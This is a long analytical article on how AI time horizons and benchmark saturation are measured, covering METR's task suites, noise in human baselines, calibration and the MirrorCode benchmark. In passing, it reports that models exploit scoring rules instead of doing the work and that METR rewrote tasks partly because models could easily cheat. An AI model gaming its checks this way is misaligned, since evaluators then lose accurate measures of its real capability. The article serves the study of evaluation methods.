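The last row shows why measuring a 99% horizon takes about 300 tasks at each length. In the formula, n is the number of tasks, and repeated runs do not increase it. If a model solves 20 tasks six times each, n is still close to 20, because runs of the same task usually have the same outcome. If the 20 tasks came from five families, and tasks in the same family always had the same outcome, n would be 5 and the bound would fall to 55%.

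If all 20 tasks take people 16 hours, and longer tasks are harder on average, the bound also implies that the model's 80% horizon is at least 16 hours. This conclusion doesn't require a fitted curve, but claiming a longer horizon does. At a slope of 1, a success rate of 86% on 16-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of about 100 hours, and at a slope of 0.6 it implies more than 300. Twenty successes don't show which slope is right, so a report should give the bound at 16 hours and leave out the larger figures.

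### How common saturation is

These checks need the results of individual runs, which many benchmarks do not publish. A rougher test needs only leaderboard scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applies such a test to 60 text-only language-model benchmarks, most of them chosen from developers' reports and widely cited papers. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems attainable. If the top scores are tied well below that level, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread them out again.

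Their saturation index compares the score of the best model, s₁, with that of the fifth best, s₅:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues count values of 0.7 or more as high saturation, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them with an index of at least 0.9.

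The share depends on an unusual choice in the standard error, which uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. A benchmark with 1,000 questions is therefore treated as if it had about 32. If the best model scores 92% on such a benchmark and the fifth best scores 90%, the index is 0.93 (very high saturation). With the full 1,000 questions, it would be 0.09 (low saturation). When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions across their data, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92). The ranking is thus more trustworthy than the figure of 29. The index also doesn't measure the ceiling separately, so it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation.

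The study then asked which design features go with lower saturation:

| Feature | Finding | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert curation | Less saturation at comparable ages | Types of curation differ in age |
| More test questions | Less saturation | The index itself depends on test size |
| Hidden test data | No clear difference | Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private |
| Open-ended answers | No clear difference | |
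| Questions not built from templates | No clear difference | Only 14 benchmarks used templates |
| Several languages | Less saturation before allowing for age | These benchmarks were 16 months younger on average |

Expert curation is the most promising of these features for someone building a suite. The evidence is only a correlation, but an effect is plausible because experts can write questions that are hard for strong models. Hiding the test data prevents models from memorising the answers but does not make an easy question harder, so there is little reason to expect it to raise a ceiling. However, four private benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

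A benchmark's age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the study considered all features together. The trend with age alone was modest, with 43% of benchmarks less than two years old saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the relationship between age and the index was not statistically significant. Evidently, even a new benchmark may not have headroom.

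### True and false ceilings

Scores can also stop rising because the tasks are faulty. Broken tasks and wrong answer keys cap the score of even a perfect model, so very strong models all level off at about the same score. In a small suite, one broken task can lower the estimate of a model's capability substantially. If a model solves 19 of 20 tasks, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 78%, compared with 86% if it solves all 20.

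According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and found that many of the tasks models frequently failed had tests that rejected working solutions. It also found that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the underlying code in training. The first fault lowers scores and the second raises them, so a plateau on such a benchmark is weak evidence about capability in either direction.

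The pattern of failures helps distinguish a true ceiling from a false one. At a true ceiling, the strongest models fail few tasks, mostly the hardest ones. At a false ceiling, strong models of different origins keep failing the same tasks, including some that look easy, and weaker models do no worse on them. The evaluator should list every task that all the strong models fail and ask a specialist who did not write the task to attempt it under the same scoring rule. A failed task may be sound but very hard, and one legitimate success, by a person or a model, shows that it can be passed. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so it had no timed human success to show that most of the long tasks could be passed.

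The tasks that models pass need inspection too. A suite can look exhausted because models exploit its scoring rule instead of doing the work. A pass mark set too low can hide differences that a graded score would reveal.

Such faults are common even in carefully built suites. In its January revision, METR removed or rewrote 55 of its original 170 tasks, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. After repairing the tasks, the evaluator should score the strongest models again. If their scores now differ, the faulty tasks caused the apparent ceiling. If the models all pass the repaired tasks, the suite needs harder ones.

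## Setting the difficulty of tasks that few can solve

A harder task helps an evaluator only if they know roughly how hard it is. The three ways to estimate difficulty all work worst on the hardest tasks.

| Source of the difficulty value | What it needs | Problem with the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Timing skilled people | Several successful attempts | Few people finish, and those who do may be unusually able |
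| Asking experts or models for an estimate | Earlier timings to check the estimates against | The earlier timings come mostly from easier tasks |
| Inferring it from models' results | Many different models, some passing and some failing | Hardly any model passes |

The first two give difficulty in hours of human work. The third gives it on a scale that has no natural unit.

### Human times and their noise

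A human baseline is a timed attempt at a task by a skilled person. METR typically collects about four per task, but only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 suite have any. The previous suite had baselines for 6 of its 14 tasks of that length, so the long tasks METR added have estimated times instead. Collecting even this incomplete set of baselines took several researcher-years.

METR's March note on modelling assumptions measured how noisy timings and estimates of task length are. For timings, METR treated the time of each successful attempt as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and used tasks that several people had completed to find the typical size of that factor. For estimates, it compared each one with later successful timings of the same task. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the true length, and about 80% of estimates within a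 factor of 4. On a logarithmic scale the standard deviations are 0.78 and 1.05, so one timed attempt gives as much information as almost two independent estimates. The figure for estimates comes from tasks that somebody eventually finished. Estimates for tasks that nobody has finished may well be worse, and there are no successful timings to check them against.

Noise of this kind makes the longest tasks in a suite look longer than they are. A task listed at 16 hours may really take 16 hours, or it may be a shorter task with an estimate that was too high, or a longer one with an estimate that was too low. Very long tasks are scarce, so estimates that were too high account for more of the list than estimates that were too low. If the logarithms of the true lengths follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², and the errors have variance v, then

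expected ln(true length) = μ + s²/(s² + v) × (ln(listed length) − μ)

The table applies this to an invented suite with a median true length of one hour and s = 1.5.

| Basis of the listed length | 80% of values fall within a factor of | Typical true length of a task listed at 16 h |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 3.8 | 6.4 h |
| One timed attempt | 2.7 | 8.9 h |
| Four timed attempts | 1.6 | 13.4 h |

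A strong model that solves the first of these tasks gets credit for a 16-hour task, when the task probably takes less than half that time. This makes the model's 50% horizon too long. Its 80% horizon tends to be too short, because some tasks listed as easy actually take a long time, and the model's failures on them flatten the curve.

As a crude first remedy, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%, but some stayed above eight hours, so a few wildly overestimated tasks do not explain the long horizons on their own. The cap does not correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task listed at six.

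### Estimating the effect of noise by adding more

METR cannot remove the noise from its task lengths, but it can add more and see what happens. The technique is called SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation, and METR applied it in four steps:

1. Assign each task length the noise it probably already has. The variance is 1.05² for an estimate and 0.78²/n for the mean of n successful attempts. METR left the very short tasks unchanged, because it had timed them differently.
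2. Add random noise with λ times that variance, which brings the total to 1 + λ times the original. Create 200 altered data sets for each value of λ and refit the success curve to each.
3. Fit a trend to the results, of the form altered horizon / original horizon = e^(gλ), where g is the rate at which noise lengthens the horizon.
4. Extend the trend back to λ = −1, where the total noise would be zero. The corrected horizon is the original multiplied by e^(−g).

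For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowers the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raises the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly change, since they lie well inside the range of task lengths.

The 36% is a rough figure. If it is right, doubling the noise variance would lengthen the horizon by about 57% on average, but in METR's simulations the effect of roughly that much extra noise ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%. METR does not rule out a true reduction anywhere between 0% and 60%. Encouragingly, the correction brings the estimates from different fits closer together. With a single slope for all models, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 8 hours 20 minutes, and SIMEX lowers it by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. But all the corrected fits assume the same amount of noise, so their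 agreement does not test that assumption.

SIMEX also assumes that the errors are random and not systematically too high or too low. If everyone who estimates long tasks is too pessimistic by the same factor, SIMEX will not detect the bias.

### Failed attempts and systematic errors

METR calculates human task times from successful attempts only, which leaves out evidence that a task is long. Suppose two people finish a task in 4 and 6 hours, and a third gives up after 10. The geometric mean of the successful times is 4.9 hours. If the third person would have needed at least 10 hours to finish, the geometric mean of all three times is at least 6.2 hours.

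In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explains that it left out failed baselines because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. That is a good reason to ignore someone who stopped after 20 minutes because of a technical fault, but a weaker one for ignoring someone who worked for ten hours without success. Failures of the second kind are likely to be more common on long tasks.

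The reanalysis that ErnestScribbler published in November 2026 puts numbers on these problems by carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in each human time | Intervals 14% wider |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons 28–47% higher |
| Shift all human times by the typical spread between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |

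The formula for the success curve explains the contrast between the first row and the last. With a slope of 0.6, a fourfold error in one task's length changes a predicted 50% chance of success to 70% or 30%. That change is small compared with the random variation in a single pass-or-fail result, and such errors partly cancel over many tasks. An error common to all tasks doesn't cancel, so if every listed time is 2.3 times too long, every horizon will be 2.3 times too long as well.

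Counting failures raises the horizons by about as much as SIMEX lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6. Multiplying the two corrections would put that model at roughly 10 to 11 hours, not far from METR's published figure. But the corrections may overlap, so this result is more a reason to distrust either one on its own than a new estimate.

ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for another bias. If the people who attempt the hardest tasks are more skilled than those who attempt the easy ones, the hard tasks will look too short relative to the rest. METR says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners, and that different conventions for human times could shift horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. It considers consistency more important than which convention is used. Consistency is hard to maintain for the hardest tasks, which perhaps only top engineers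 can finish.

### Asking models for the human time

Expert estimates are cheaper than timings, and estimates from language models are cheaper still. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used language-model estimates for a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks because timing people was too expensive. Four models estimated how long a median AI researcher working without AI would need to reach each of five scores, from 25% to 95%. The models had the full task description, the rules for the imagined researcher, and examples of code that had reached various scores.

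The four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The author estimated three of the tasks before seeing the models' answers, and those estimates were lower than the models' by a factor of 3 for a score of 25% and a factor of 8 for a score of 95%. The models' estimates give Opus 4.6 a horizon of 37.7 hours. Scaling them to match the author's makes the horizons 3 to 8 times shorter and brings them close to METR's, which the author thinks is probably a coincidence. Nobody has timed a person on any of these tasks, so there is no way to tell which set of estimates is more accurate.

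The unit also needs to be defined as work done with or without AI help. The imagined researcher had none, whereas METR allowed the people it timed on RE-Bench to use language models. A task that takes an hour with AI help is harder than one that takes an hour without it, and the difference grows as the assistants improve.

A developer or evaluator who relies on estimates should therefore collect several for each task, have some of the estimators also judge tasks with known times, and correct for any consistent error. The correction works only if the error is similar for an eight-hour task and a 40-hour one, but the WeirdML comparison suggests that it may grow with difficulty.

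### Human time and difficulty for AI

Even a perfectly measured human time may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. In the WeirdML data, fitting only the high score thresholds gave GPT-5 a shorter horizon than fitting only the low ones. If human time fully captured difficulty, the two horizons would match. A task may take a person ten hours because it needs an original idea or because it needs a lot of routine code, and a model has a much bigger advantage in the second case.

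Nguyen and Fithian examined the relationship on METR's 228 tasks, using the results of 26 models. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time lowers a model's log odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replace the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f:

log odds = α − β f(log₂ t)

α reflects the model's capability, and β is a slope common to all models. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve built from short polynomial pieces. It can level off but never fall as tasks get longer. All 26 models share f, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR earlier tried a separate spline for each model and found no improvement, probably because each spline had too little data to fit.

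A second version also gives every task its own difficulty, which is the value of f for the task's human time plus a random deviation for its family and another for the task itself. This version allows repeated runs of the same task to have similar outcomes. To test both versions, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions predicted better on all 12 measures of accuracy than a logistic curve with a shared slope. The gain came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, all three curves are nearly the same.

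The reason is that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of human time adds a tenth of a unit of difficulty in that range and one unit elsewhere. The range contains almost four doublings, so a model's horizon grows fifteenfold when its ability rises by about 0.4 units, which is less than it needs for one doubling elsewhere.

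This distorts METR's published horizons less than one might expect. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the capability levels from their second version, the levels matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. A straight line fitted through the whole suite passes over the flat stretch. So METR's numbers are better read as capability levels labelled in hours than as the exact lengths of tasks that models complete half the time.

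The same problem could recur among the longest tasks, where it would matter more. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than METR's 30-hour maximum should follow the same linear trend. If f is flat from 30 to 100 hours, horizons will jump after a modest improvement, and if it is steep, they will appear to stall. The evaluator cannot detect either from a linear fit and has to plot the difficulty of the new tasks against their human times, which is possible only once some models have begun to solve them.

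Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, while unusually hard tasks lower the success rate. But METR fits its curve to the raw results, which already include the unusually hard tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's second version averages over the same kind of variation, and its curves for the strongest models still nearly match the simple ones, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold correction.

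Outside METR's suite, human time predicts difficulty much less well. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) compared difficulty inferred from model results with median human time on 1,676 tasks and found a rank correlation of only about 0.42. Its predictions of human time on benchmarks left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.46, but this varied widely between benchmarks. METR also found only a weak relationship on video-understanding tasks.

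An obvious improvement would be to adjust human time for the features that make a task easier or harder for AI. One analyst with access to METR's tasks tried to identify these features. GPT-5.4 explored each task's environment and rated the task on about 25 yes-or-no properties, such as whether a model can check its score with little effort, whether the work is pure software engineering, and whether known methods are enough. The analyst then compared these ratings with how far four recent models' average success rates deviated from the rates their fitted curves predicted.

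The three properties that the analyst had named in advance as the most promising all had small effects with wide intervals, and one effect was in the wrong direction. Among the other properties, only solvability by known methods was significant, and barely so, on one of three measures. Such properties may still matter, because METR's tasks are all fairly similar, the ratings were coarse, and errors in the human times could have hidden a real pattern. For now, an evaluator has no tested formula for correcting a human time and needs to look at what models solve.

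### Inferring difficulty from model results

In item response theory, calibration means estimating the difficulty of tasks from the results of test-takers, which here are models. One common procedure holds the models' capability levels fixed and finds the difficulty for each task that makes the results most probable. It then holds the difficulties fixed, updates the capability levels, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The evaluator has to choose how large a unit is and also where zero lies, because adding the same amount to every level and every difficulty would leave all predictions unchanged.

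The information formula also applies to estimating a task's difficulty. Each model adds β²p(1−p) to the information about that difficulty, so a model that is almost certain to fail adds almost nothing. Examination boards can try out a question on thousands of candidates, but an AI evaluator often has only a few dozen models, and only the newest have abilities close to the difficulty of the hardest tasks.

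The next table illustrates the difference with 26 invented models whose capabilities are spaced half a unit of log odds apart. It assumes a slope of 1, known capability levels and one run per task. The last column replaces the models with 1,000 test-takers spread evenly over the same range.

| Task difficulty, relative to the strongest model's level | Strongest model's chance | Chance that all 26 models fail | Standard error, 26 models | Standard error, 1,000 test-takers |
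|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 below | 99.8% | about 0% | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Equal | 50% | 13% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| 2 above | 12% | 72% | 1.8 | 0.32 |
| 4 above | 2% | 95% | 4.7 | 0.83 |

Even for tasks in the middle of the difficulty range, testing 26 models gives a 95% interval for a task's difficulty of 1.4 units each way. A model that seems to have a 50% chance of solving such a task could have anywhere from a 20% to an 80% chance. For the hardest tasks, the standard error means little, because the most likely outcome is that every model fails.

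When every model fails a task, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of its difficulty, because a harder task always makes universal failure more probable. Likewise, it gives no finite capability level for a model that solves every task. The evaluator gets only a lower bound on the difficulty, and in this example the bound is weak. The 95% lower bound is half a unit below the strongest model's level, and at that difficulty the model would succeed 62% of the time. The 26 failures therefore do not prove that the task is beyond the strongest model, and a broken task would produce the same failures.

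Running the same models again reduces the noise in each model's results but does not add test-takers, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. In their simulations, the error in task difficulty fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many. Models also resemble one another, so a hundred variants of one model give far less information about task difficulty than a hundred independent test-takers. Among more than 6,000 models with results on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 57 academic subjects, those derived from the Mistral models formed a visible cluster of their own.

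Takayama and Shimizu propose getting more information from each model by using the probability it assigns to the correct answer. A model that gives the right option 45% and one that gives it 5% may both answer wrongly, but the first comes much closer. Their method fits a single logistic curve to probabilities and right-or-wrong scores together, assuming that a model's average probability equals its chance of a correct answer. In simulations that began with 100 models scored only as right or wrong, adding 50 with probabilities reduced the error in task difficulty slightly more than adding another 100 scored as right or wrong. But adding a few right-or-wrong records to 100 models with probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method gives every response equal weight.

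The simulations assumed that both formats measure the same thing, which was not quite true on MMLU. For 22 models with both kinds of record, right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher capability estimates than probabilities did. Much of the gap arises because a model that puts 60% on the correct option scores 1 when it has to pick one answer, but 0.6 when it is scored on that probability.

This approach is of little use for the hardest tasks because it needs a fixed set of answers and a model that answers at once. Many reasoning models work through a problem first, so no direct probability is available, and a 16-hour programming task has no list of options. Another problem is that some questions have no meaningful difficulty value, however many models attempt them. In MMLU's high school mathematics, the hardest of the six subjects that Takayama and Shimizu list in detail, 121 of the 270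 questions had an estimated slope of zero, meaning that more capable models were no more likely to get them right.

Nguyen and Fithian's second version combines human times with model results. It starts with the difficulty that f predicts from a task's human time, then adjusts that estimate as models succeed or fail at the task. This gives a finite value even to a task no model has solved, but that value depends largely on the human time and on the assumption that f continues smoothly. For most of METR's longest tasks, the human time is itself an estimate, so timing even one or two more people on those tasks would improve the scale more than timing people on tasks that models already solve some of the time.

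## Building harder tasks

Once evaluators can place hard tasks on the difficulty scale, they have to decide which ones to build. They could collect whatever hard tasks are available and then check how precisely those tasks measure capability. Or they can design to a target, first choosing the range of capability levels to measure and the widest acceptable interval, then working out how many tasks each part of the scale needs.

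### Designing to a target

The precision formulas depend only on the ratio of task length to time horizon, so an evaluator can plan a suite in multiples of the best current model's horizon. Suppose the target is a 95% interval that extends no more than a factor of 3 each way, both for today's best model and for later models with up to four times its horizon. The table compares three suites of 60 unrelated tasks. Each suite has six task lengths, each double the previous one. The slope is 0.6, but the evaluator has to estimate it from the results. The entries are the factors by which the interval extends each way.

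| Model's horizon, as a multiple of today's best | Longest tasks at 1×, ten per length | Longest tasks at 8×, ten per length | Longest tasks at 8×, half of all tasks at 4× and 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 23 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 80 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 16 | over 400 | 9.1 | 7.4 |

Only the suite in the last column meets the target. It has five tasks at each of the two shortest lengths, ten at each of the middle two and 15 at each of the longest two. The evaluator gives up some precision on today's best model to get more on its successors. Tightening the target to a factor of 2 over the same range would take about 150 tasks in the same proportions.

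Existing suites contain many easy tasks. By one count, 82 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite take people less than about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 solves 98% of them. These tasks are still useful for placing older models on the same scale, but they do little to measure the newest ones.

Spacing tasks evenly by length works only where difficulty rises steadily with the time humans need, and it does not between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. An evaluator can make such a plot early by trying a few draft tasks of each length on current models before paying for the rest.

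### How long a suite lasts

According to Kinniment and colleagues, time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. If the hardest tasks in a suite are R times as long as the best model's horizon, the time until that horizon reaches them is

lifetime = doubling time × log₂ R

For R = 8 this is 3.6 × 3 = 10.8 months, or about 11 months. After that, the best model solves half of even the hardest tasks. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. The suite would last 13 months with the 131-day doubling time from METR's January data, and 21 months with the seven-month doubling time METR first reported.

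The suite stops meeting its precision target earlier than that. The best of the three suites in the table is precise to within a factor of 3 when models' horizons have quadrupled, after about seven months, but only to within a factor of 3.9 when horizons match its longest tasks. If the suite takes six months to build, horizons will have roughly tripled by the time it is ready, and less than five of the 11 months will be left.

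Building much longer tasks at the start makes a suite last longer but takes a lot of work. To last two years, a suite would need tasks about 100 times as long as the best model's horizon. The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues report for a public model is 27 hours, so these tasks would take a person about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. An evaluator could instead keep adding longer tasks over time. To have as many tasks per doubling of length as the last suite in the table, they would have to add 15 tasks, each twice as long as the previous longest, every 3.6 months, or 50 a year.

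### Variants of one task or unrelated tasks

These counts are for unrelated tasks. Variants of an existing task take less work to make, since the evaluator can reuse the software environment and the scoring rule, but they add less information. If results on a task and its variants have a correlation of ρ, even an unlimited number of equally difficult variants provides only as much information as 1/ρ unrelated tasks. With a correlation of 0.3, that is about 3.3 tasks.

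The best family size therefore depends on costs. Let F be the cost of setting up a new family and V the additional cost of each task in it, including human baselines. For a given precision, the cheapest number of tasks per family is

n = √((F/V) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

Survey statisticians use the same formula to decide how many households to interview in each village. For short tasks, setting up a family might cost ten times as much as adding a variant. With a correlation of 0.3, the best family size is then about five. For tasks that take weeks, human baselines are likely to make up most of the cost, and each variant needs its own. If F and V are equal, the best size is between one and two, so variants save little money on very long tasks, which are the tasks an evaluator most needs.

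### METR's expansion in January 2026

METR's January 2026 revision of its task suite was a natural test of how much adding longer tasks helps. All 73 new tasks came from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks. METR had left them out of the original time-horizon study, but they later passed its quality checks. METR also removed 15 tasks and updated 53, changing the definitions of 27, the human completion times of 13, and both for another 13.

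The suite grew by 34%, while the number of tasks rated at eight hours or more roughly doubled. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the interval fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times, as METR reports. METR's figures for other models show how unevenly the expansion helped:

| Model | Upper end ÷ lower end, 170 tasks | Upper end ÷ lower end, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 | 3.3 |
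| o3 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 | 4.3 |

On a logarithmic scale, the interval for Opus 4.5 became 40% narrower. Adding 34% more tasks of the old mix would have narrowed it by about 14%, and narrowing it by 40% with that mix would have taken almost three times as many tasks. The narrowing therefore came mostly from where the new tasks were on the scale. Intervals for weaker models changed much less because the old suite already had tasks both above and below their levels.

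METR switched to new evaluation software at the same time, but this does not explain the improvement. When it ran Opus 4.5 on the old tasks with both systems, the upper limits were 1,285 and 1,258 minutes.

The expansion also had drawbacks. METR believes that the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them, and that the suite now measures a slightly different quantity. An evaluator can reduce this problem by writing down the selection rules before building any tasks. METR also re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, in part because some were no longer publicly available and others needed major changes to their scaffolds. When a developer retires a model, an evaluator may therefore never be able to link its old results to a new suite.

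METR had enlarged its task suite by finishing tasks from its backlog, but the suite did not stay hard enough for long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already calls for still longer tasks. Building those required new designs.

### MirrorCode

One of the new designs was MirrorCode, a programming benchmark that METR funded and developed with the research organisation Epoch AI. In each task, a model must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. As Epoch AI explains, the new program must reproduce the original's output exactly, including on tests the model never sees. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that rebuilding the hardest would take an engineer weeks to months without AI help.

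In this design, the original program acts as both the specification and the answer key, so nobody has to write a scoring rule for a project that takes weeks. Existing software also provides a large stock of targets. But the tasks are unusual, because engineers rarely get a complete and exact definition of what their program must do, and the tasks in METR's suite don't have one either. A METR researcher acknowledged that MirrorCode had turned out less representative of the existing suite, and that models had partially saturated MirrorCode while it was still in development.

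Rein (2026) announced the first *MirrorCode* results for METR in April. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. After the full release in June, Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit of the same size, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The top of that range is more than eight times the bottom, so it is a very loose estimate of difficulty.

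A success on a task of this length is only weak evidence against METR's estimate that Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours. The model's fitted curve is so flat that it predicts a 24% chance of solving a two-week task and an 8% chance of solving a 17-week one. A few successes on very long tasks are therefore consistent with the estimate, but a high success rate across many such tasks would be stronger evidence against it. Cotra judges that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours in March on extremely well-specified software tasks. Adding MirrorCode to METR's suite would therefore have mixed two kinds of task with different relationships between length and difficulty, and the fitted horizon would have depended on the proportion of each.

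Models may also have seen the original programs in training, because all the targets are open source. Epoch AI screened for memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed on others that showed signs of memorisation, so memorisation does not explain all the successes, although it may still raise scores.

When the benchmark came out, it still had room to measure stronger models. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that the leading model, Opus 4.7, scored 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks. Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI*, quotes the developers' finding that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. But the leaderboard's 30 tasks overstate its precision, because they consist of 15 programs, each in two programming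 languages. If results for the two versions of a program correlate at 0.5, the 30 tasks give only as much precision as 20 independent ones, and at 0.8, about 17. Epoch AI runs each task three times, but this does not add programs.

Very long tasks are also slow to run. One attempt at one of the largest cost $2,600 and took 19 days of continuous work, which is about a sixth of the current doubling time of models' time horizons.

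### METR's tasks of November 2026

In November 2026, METR published results on a new set of harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the new tasks with checkable answers. The January suite could not have supported such an estimate because it was unreliable above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

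In March, Cotra guessed that horizons on software tasks like those in METR's suite would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, and doubted that METR could build enough similar tasks to measure horizons that long. The November figure is well below that guess and close to the 24 hours Cotra forecast in January. But the new tasks differ from the old ones, so the comparison doesn't show which forecast was better.

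The larger concern is that a suite built to be scored cheaply is likely to concentrate on the work at which models improve fastest. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Evaluators also prefer tasks that a program can check, because they cost much less to score.

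METR addressed this problem by adding tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On the coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues find that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks, but thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work, Newsroom America reports. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do 27 hours of research whose value only an expert can judge. Such research is also poorly suited to pass-or-fail grading, and often needs a score that records degrees of quality.

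### Whether more long tasks are only a matter of money

In spring 2026, critics of METR's wide intervals argued that the problem was easy to fix. They wrote that METR had enough money and only needed to add long tasks, particularly ones that take people between 16 hours and five days. METR's researchers agreed that they had too few long tasks and said they were working on it, but denied that money was the only obstacle.

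The direct cost is fairly easy to estimate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Timing two people on every task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, which the post estimates would cost more than a million dollars. METR's job advertisement *Contractor Software Engineers* offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. At those rates, the 3,200 hours would cost between $320,000 and $800,000, plus the cost of any failed attempts.

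For the last suite in the design table, where the best current horizon is 27 hours, the longest tasks would take 216 hours, or more than five working weeks. Two baselines for each of the 60 tasks would take about 11,500 hours and cost between $1.2 million and $2.9 million at the same rates. The 15 longest tasks would account for more than half of that cost. Each further doubling of their length would double their cost and keep the suite useful for only another 3.6 months.

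A well-funded evaluator could pay this, so the critics have a point, but finding the people is harder. METR advertised part-time work that required at least 16 hours in total, half of what a single 32-hour task needs. Someone who can finish a five-week engineering project alone usually has a job, and the longer a task is, the fewer people can finish it. A baseline also takes at least as long as the task, and models keep improving in the meantime.

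An evaluator doesn't have to time people on every task, because the errors that matter most are those that all the task lengths share. The evaluator could time people on a random sample of the long tasks and use the results to correct expert estimates for the rest. This would catch much of the shared error at a fraction of the cost. The financial case is therefore stronger than METR's costs for full baselines suggest.

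Funding does less to improve validity. One METR researcher expects the difficulty of building and baselining tasks to grow exponentially while the results become less meaningful. Most work that takes a person more than 16 hours depends on colleagues, earlier decisions and information that nobody has written down. To let a program score such work, the evaluator has to remove these dependencies, and the resulting task may hardly resemble real work of the same length.

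The researcher also thinks that how much AI speeds up work matters more than the time horizon for predicting AI's effects. Cheaper methods are being developed, including using AI judges calibrated against known task lengths to rate difficulty, and using observational data. Many of these methods would not give results in human hours. METR might then be able to tell whether the next year's models make people ten times as productive, but not whether the models' time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

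### When long projects split into shorter ones

Cotra raises a deeper doubt about whether very long tasks are really long. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split among several people because each step depends on the one before. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is easier to split, but its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project often benefits from a written plan and a division of labour, and a team nearly always divides a project that takes years. Cotra compares such projects to a school mathematics test with 100 questions, which is really 100 tasks of thirty seconds each.

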